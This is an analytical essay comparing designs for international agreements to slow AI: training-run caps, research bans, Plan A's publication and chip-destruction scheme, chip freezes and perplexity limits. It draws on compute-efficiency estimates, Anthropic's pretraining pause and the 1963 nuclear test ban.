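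### Powerful AI on modest hardware

All these estimates assume that future AI systems will learn roughly as today's language models do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that they will not. He expects someone to discover a very different learning algorithm, closer to that of the human brain. He guesses that about one gaming graphics card could then both train from scratch and run an AI system as capable and fast as a person.

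Byrnes argues from the human brain that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that developers have been making up for that lack with enormous amounts of compute and labor. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, seems to use much the same learning algorithm throughout, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. The human brain also had little time to evolve after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed.

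If Byrnes is right, inspectors will have little to look for. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and that knowing the location and activity of every giant data center would help only marginally. He also expects very little warning, because it might take no more than 30 person-years to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that far surpasses people.

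Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a less extreme estimate of how far efficiency could rise. It starts from an AI system that can fully automate AI research and took 10^28 FLOP to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would cut that by a factor of about 10,000, to 10^24 FLOP. This equals the cap in the Scher draft, and 290 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days. A gaming card that sustained 10^14 FLOP per second would need more than 300 years. Byrnes's guess therefore requires learning to take far less compute than Forethought estimates for a human.

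AI training might become more efficient than human learning, however. Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 before reaching a ceiling, though it admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. Even a 10^6-fold improvement would reduce the compute needed for training to 10^22 FLOP, which one eight-chip server can complete in 36 days.

There are good reasons to doubt that such an algorithm will appear soon. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for one. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he gives examples of simple ideas that people took a long time to find, such as wheels on suitcases. He does not defend his hardware estimate in the essay, and he suggests that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Language models have progressed rapidly since he wrote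 in June 2025, which makes it less likely that they lack something essential. But a method that needs far less compute may still exist, and AI systems that do research could help someone find it.

The possibility that a single device could be enough for a dangerous training run undermines training-run caps as much as research limits. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not prevent a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Even close control of consumer electronics would not help much. *AI 2040* suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI if production grows to about twice its current level, but this assumes that a dangerous training run needs a large share of the world's devices. If one device is enough, people already own far too many for the redesign to prevent such a run.

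The United States and China could then each run many copies without the other knowing, and neither could prove that it was not doing so. Each would have to trust that the other was too afraid of the technology to use it. For an algorithm this efficient, the reply fails for training as well as for running a few copies, and an agreement could work only by preventing the discovery. That would require limiting research with toy models, which Byrnes thinks is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

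## Whether an agreement should limit compute, research or both

Governments that want to slow AI have to decide what to do about research they can only partly check. They could ban it anyway, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes. They could follow Plan A and publish the research while the number of chips grows. Or they could tolerate better algorithms and restrict chips more tightly. What inspectors check and how cheats evade them would differ under each design.

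### Banning research as well as large training runs

Developers could get around a limit on compute or algorithms alone, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts both. It has exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and could stay in force for decades. The treaty also needs global enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

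A research ban can protect the training-run cap even if inspectors can't fully verify compliance with the ban. Most companies and universities would obey the law, so efficiency would rise more slowly. If the ban held efficiency gains to 26% a year, it would take more than 15 years before eight H100s could do what takes 290 today. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take a little over three.

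The ban remains weakest against a government that does the research itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

### Publishing research and letting compute grow

Plan A allows some progress, mostly through larger training runs, because the AI Futures Project wants more capable AI systems to help with safety research. Extra compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable text.

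All training and experiments would take place in research data centers, which would publish nearly all their code and results. Separate data centers would serve customers, mostly in private, and could run only approved models. Inspectors there would have to confirm that nobody was training or experimenting, which is easier than judging whether a particular experiment is forbidden.

An evaluator at METR argues for publication in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. The evaluator had just led a review of risks at several AI companies, where METR had to justify its questions in advance and the companies could redact what it published. If everyone could read the training code, the evaluator argues, checking whether a company followed an agreed rule would be "seamless and almost trivial". Researchers at rival companies would have both the expertise and the motive to report violations.

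Publication would reveal violations only in data centers that keep accurate logs, and it would give covert projects new methods. The AI Futures Project has compared three degrees of openness, and its members' rough estimates of how much would leak under each are below.

| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress that leaks | All progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
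|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Keep research on guarded sites and release redacted reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Keep researchers on site and release almost nothing | 14% | 7% | 0% |

The third column follows from a simple formula:

leaked progress = s × a + (1 − s) × w

Here s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms and data, a is the fraction of that progress that leaks, and w is the fraction of model weights that leaks. The estimates assume that s is 0.5. With full publication, a is 0.67 and w is 0.10, so about 38% of progress leaks. If all progress came from algorithms and data, the figure would be 67%. Publication is therefore much riskier in an agreement that relies on better software than in one that relies on more chips.

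Plan A would keep the model weights secret. As one safeguard, it would limit data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second and give the public a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a thief could still remove a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in about 12 days. The limit would slow a theft and give others time to notice, but it would not be enough to prevent it.

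The METR evaluator calls full publication "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects a narrower system that relies on outside auditors. Publication is also hard to reverse, because people will still know what a government has already released even if it stops releasing new research.

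The AI Futures Project recommends publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. That is reasonable if hidden projects are small and the rules keep algorithmic progress slow. The case for publication is weaker if the only goal is verification, because publication helps most with checking declared companies and does the most harm when a state is hiding a project.

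### Davidson's objection to the growing stock of chips

In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. The plan would hold back software from about 2030 while companies kept adding chips. Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much AI compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

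An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A defector could also start using every method that companies had published but regulators had banned.

A fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an α of 0.7 in the simple formula used earlier for covert projects. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a slightly stronger relationship, in which a tenfold cut in research compute makes the explosion six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8, or an α between about 0.54 and 0.9). The table applies several values of α to both dangers.

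| α | Time for a covert project with 0.5% of research compute to do one year of the open projects' work | Length of a one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.8 years | 115 days | 37 days |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| 0.7 | 41 years | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 0.9 | 118 years | 5.8 days | 2.2 hours |

The shortest times in the table are implausible, because some experiments take days or weeks however many chips a company has. But the table does show a tension in Plan A. The more strongly progress depends on compute, the more the threat to the parties shifts from small covert projects to the chips in declared data centers.

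Davidson had raised this problem with the AI Futures Project in comments on a draft of the plan. The project's answer is to make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build almost all its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the rival government.

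If the deal broke down, each country could destroy its own data centers before the other seized them. Both would then be left with reserves of chips proportional to their pre-deal shares of compute. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A violation that took several days to detect might be over before anyone acted. The violator could also disable the shutdown controls, defend its data centers or copy its models elsewhere.

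Even a government that detected the violation in time might not retaliate, because it would lose its own data centers too. To prevent a quick recovery, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and new robot-run industry, which by then could be most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests governments could program highly reliable AI systems to attack a violator's data centers without waiting for human approval. That would reduce the chance of hesitation, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

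These doubts are serious because the AI Futures Project itself expects breakdown to be a bigger risk than cheating. One of its members estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. Another estimates around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act.

The project has conceded part of the argument. *Suggestions For Further Work* says a version of Plan A could answer Davidson by limiting capability mainly through compute instead of algorithms, and that this version would be "more enforceable" than the published plan.

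### Freezing chips and tolerating better algorithms

Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. Governments would have fewer chips to worry about if the agreement collapsed. They could also change course more easily, since they could add chips later if software progress proved too dangerous. A government that had spent years building data centers would be reluctant to destroy them.

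Davidson is unsure this would be safer. Companies might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, and software improvements are more likely than hardware improvements to reach covert projects. He suggests tighter security, methods that work well only at large scale, and software designed for chips that covert projects don't have.

This version still needs some control over research to keep software progress slow. A critic of Plan A has proposed a looser approach, in which governments would restrict compute heavily and rely on the shortage to slow algorithmic progress. The critic guesses that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

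That guess is plausible only if a shortage of compute greatly slows algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If dangerous AI is three years away at that pace, it requires about 3,400 times today's effective compute. If physical compute were frozen, efficiency gains alone would take 7.4 years to reach that level at threefold a year, or 20 years at 1.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach estimates for small models. The critic's figure is therefore consistent with most efficiency gains depending on scale.

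Under the looser version, inspectors would not have to decide which experiments were legal, but they would still have to find existing chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A freeze would also stop legal projects from pulling further ahead of a hidden one through growth in compute alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting the result of training instead of compute or research. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. A developer would reach this limit whether it used more chips or better algorithms so, unlike a fixed FLOP cap, the limit would not weaken as algorithms improved.

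However, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge a perplexity limit less useful than other ways to slow AI. Developers could manipulate the measure, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses advances made after pre-training. Inspectors also couldn't test models they didn't know about.

### Anthropic's pause in pretraining

Anthropic recently limited training without stopping research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies should slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted a passage announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security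 of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Amodei considered six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model, however, projected that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

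In the model, pretraining stops but research and development continue, which probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic's researchers can keep using existing AI models to run experiments and develop better methods. If efficiency grows threefold a year, six weeks of research makes the delayed training run about 13% more efficient. At ninefold a year, the gain is about 29%. Anthropic gets its next AI model later, but that model should be better, and in the meantime its researchers use AI systems that are only somewhat weaker.

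The same group projects larger effects from measures that act on research directly. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland assumes that companies start in January 2027 and apply the wait to every improvement in their models.

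In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by 37 days. The delays are not longer because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A waiting period slows research each time a stronger model appears, whereas Anthropic's pause in pretraining happens once. The 15% cap on research compute that Dean and Larsen propose has a longer estimated delay of about a year.

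All these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence. They suggest that a brief pause in training achieves little if research continues, but they are poor evidence about a permanent cap on training runs, which would limit the size of every later model rather than delay one run by six weeks. A short pause can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as giving a company time to protect its weights.

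### The nuclear test ban of 1963

The 1963 test ban is a precedent for limiting only what states can verify. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but exempted underground tests because of the dispute over on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to test underground for decades.

The precedent shows that rivals can reach a useful agreement without solving the hardest verification problem. It also suggests that if an AI treaty capped training but not research, companies and governments would probably put more effort into algorithms, just as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

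The comparison fails in an important way, however, because research on algorithms would steadily weaken a training-run cap, while underground testing did not undo the treaty's main public health benefit, which was less radioactive fallout.

Underground nuclear tests shake the ground, so distant instruments can detect many of them, and better instruments can detect smaller ones. An AI experiment on one server gives off no comparable signal. As AI research becomes more efficient, the smallest project worth worrying about may become harder to detect even if inspectors' tools improve.

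The division in the 1963 test ban treaty also doesn't exactly match the one between training and research. The treaty's parties could verify the ban without entering each other's territory. Among the AI proposals, only a high cap on training runs, around 10^27 FLOP, comes close to that standard. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require on-site inspections, and underground tests were left out of the treaty because banning them would have required inspections too.

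Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as states have often done in arms control. A high training-run cap could be an early stage, but postponing a research limit would weaken that cap. The nuclear powers, by contrast, could leave underground testing for later without weakening the ban they had signed.

### The designs compared

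| Design | What it limits | What inspectors must verify | Breach they are least able to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training-run cap alone | The size of each training run | That no large cluster is hidden and declared clusters stay under the cap | A run spread across several small hidden sites |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs, unmonitored chips and research toward superintelligence | Where chips are, what they do and whether researchers have stopped forbidden work | A state's small experiments on undeclared servers |
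| Plan A | Mainly algorithmic progress, while compute grows under joint control | That research logs are complete, customer data centers run only approved models and few chips are missing | A small covert project that uses published methods |
| Frozen chip supply, with algorithms left free | The number of chips | That nobody adds chips or factories and existing chips are accounted for | Use of chips that a state hid before the freeze |
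| Perplexity limit | How well newly trained models predict text | That developers submit every new model and measure it in the same way | A model that nobody submits for testing |
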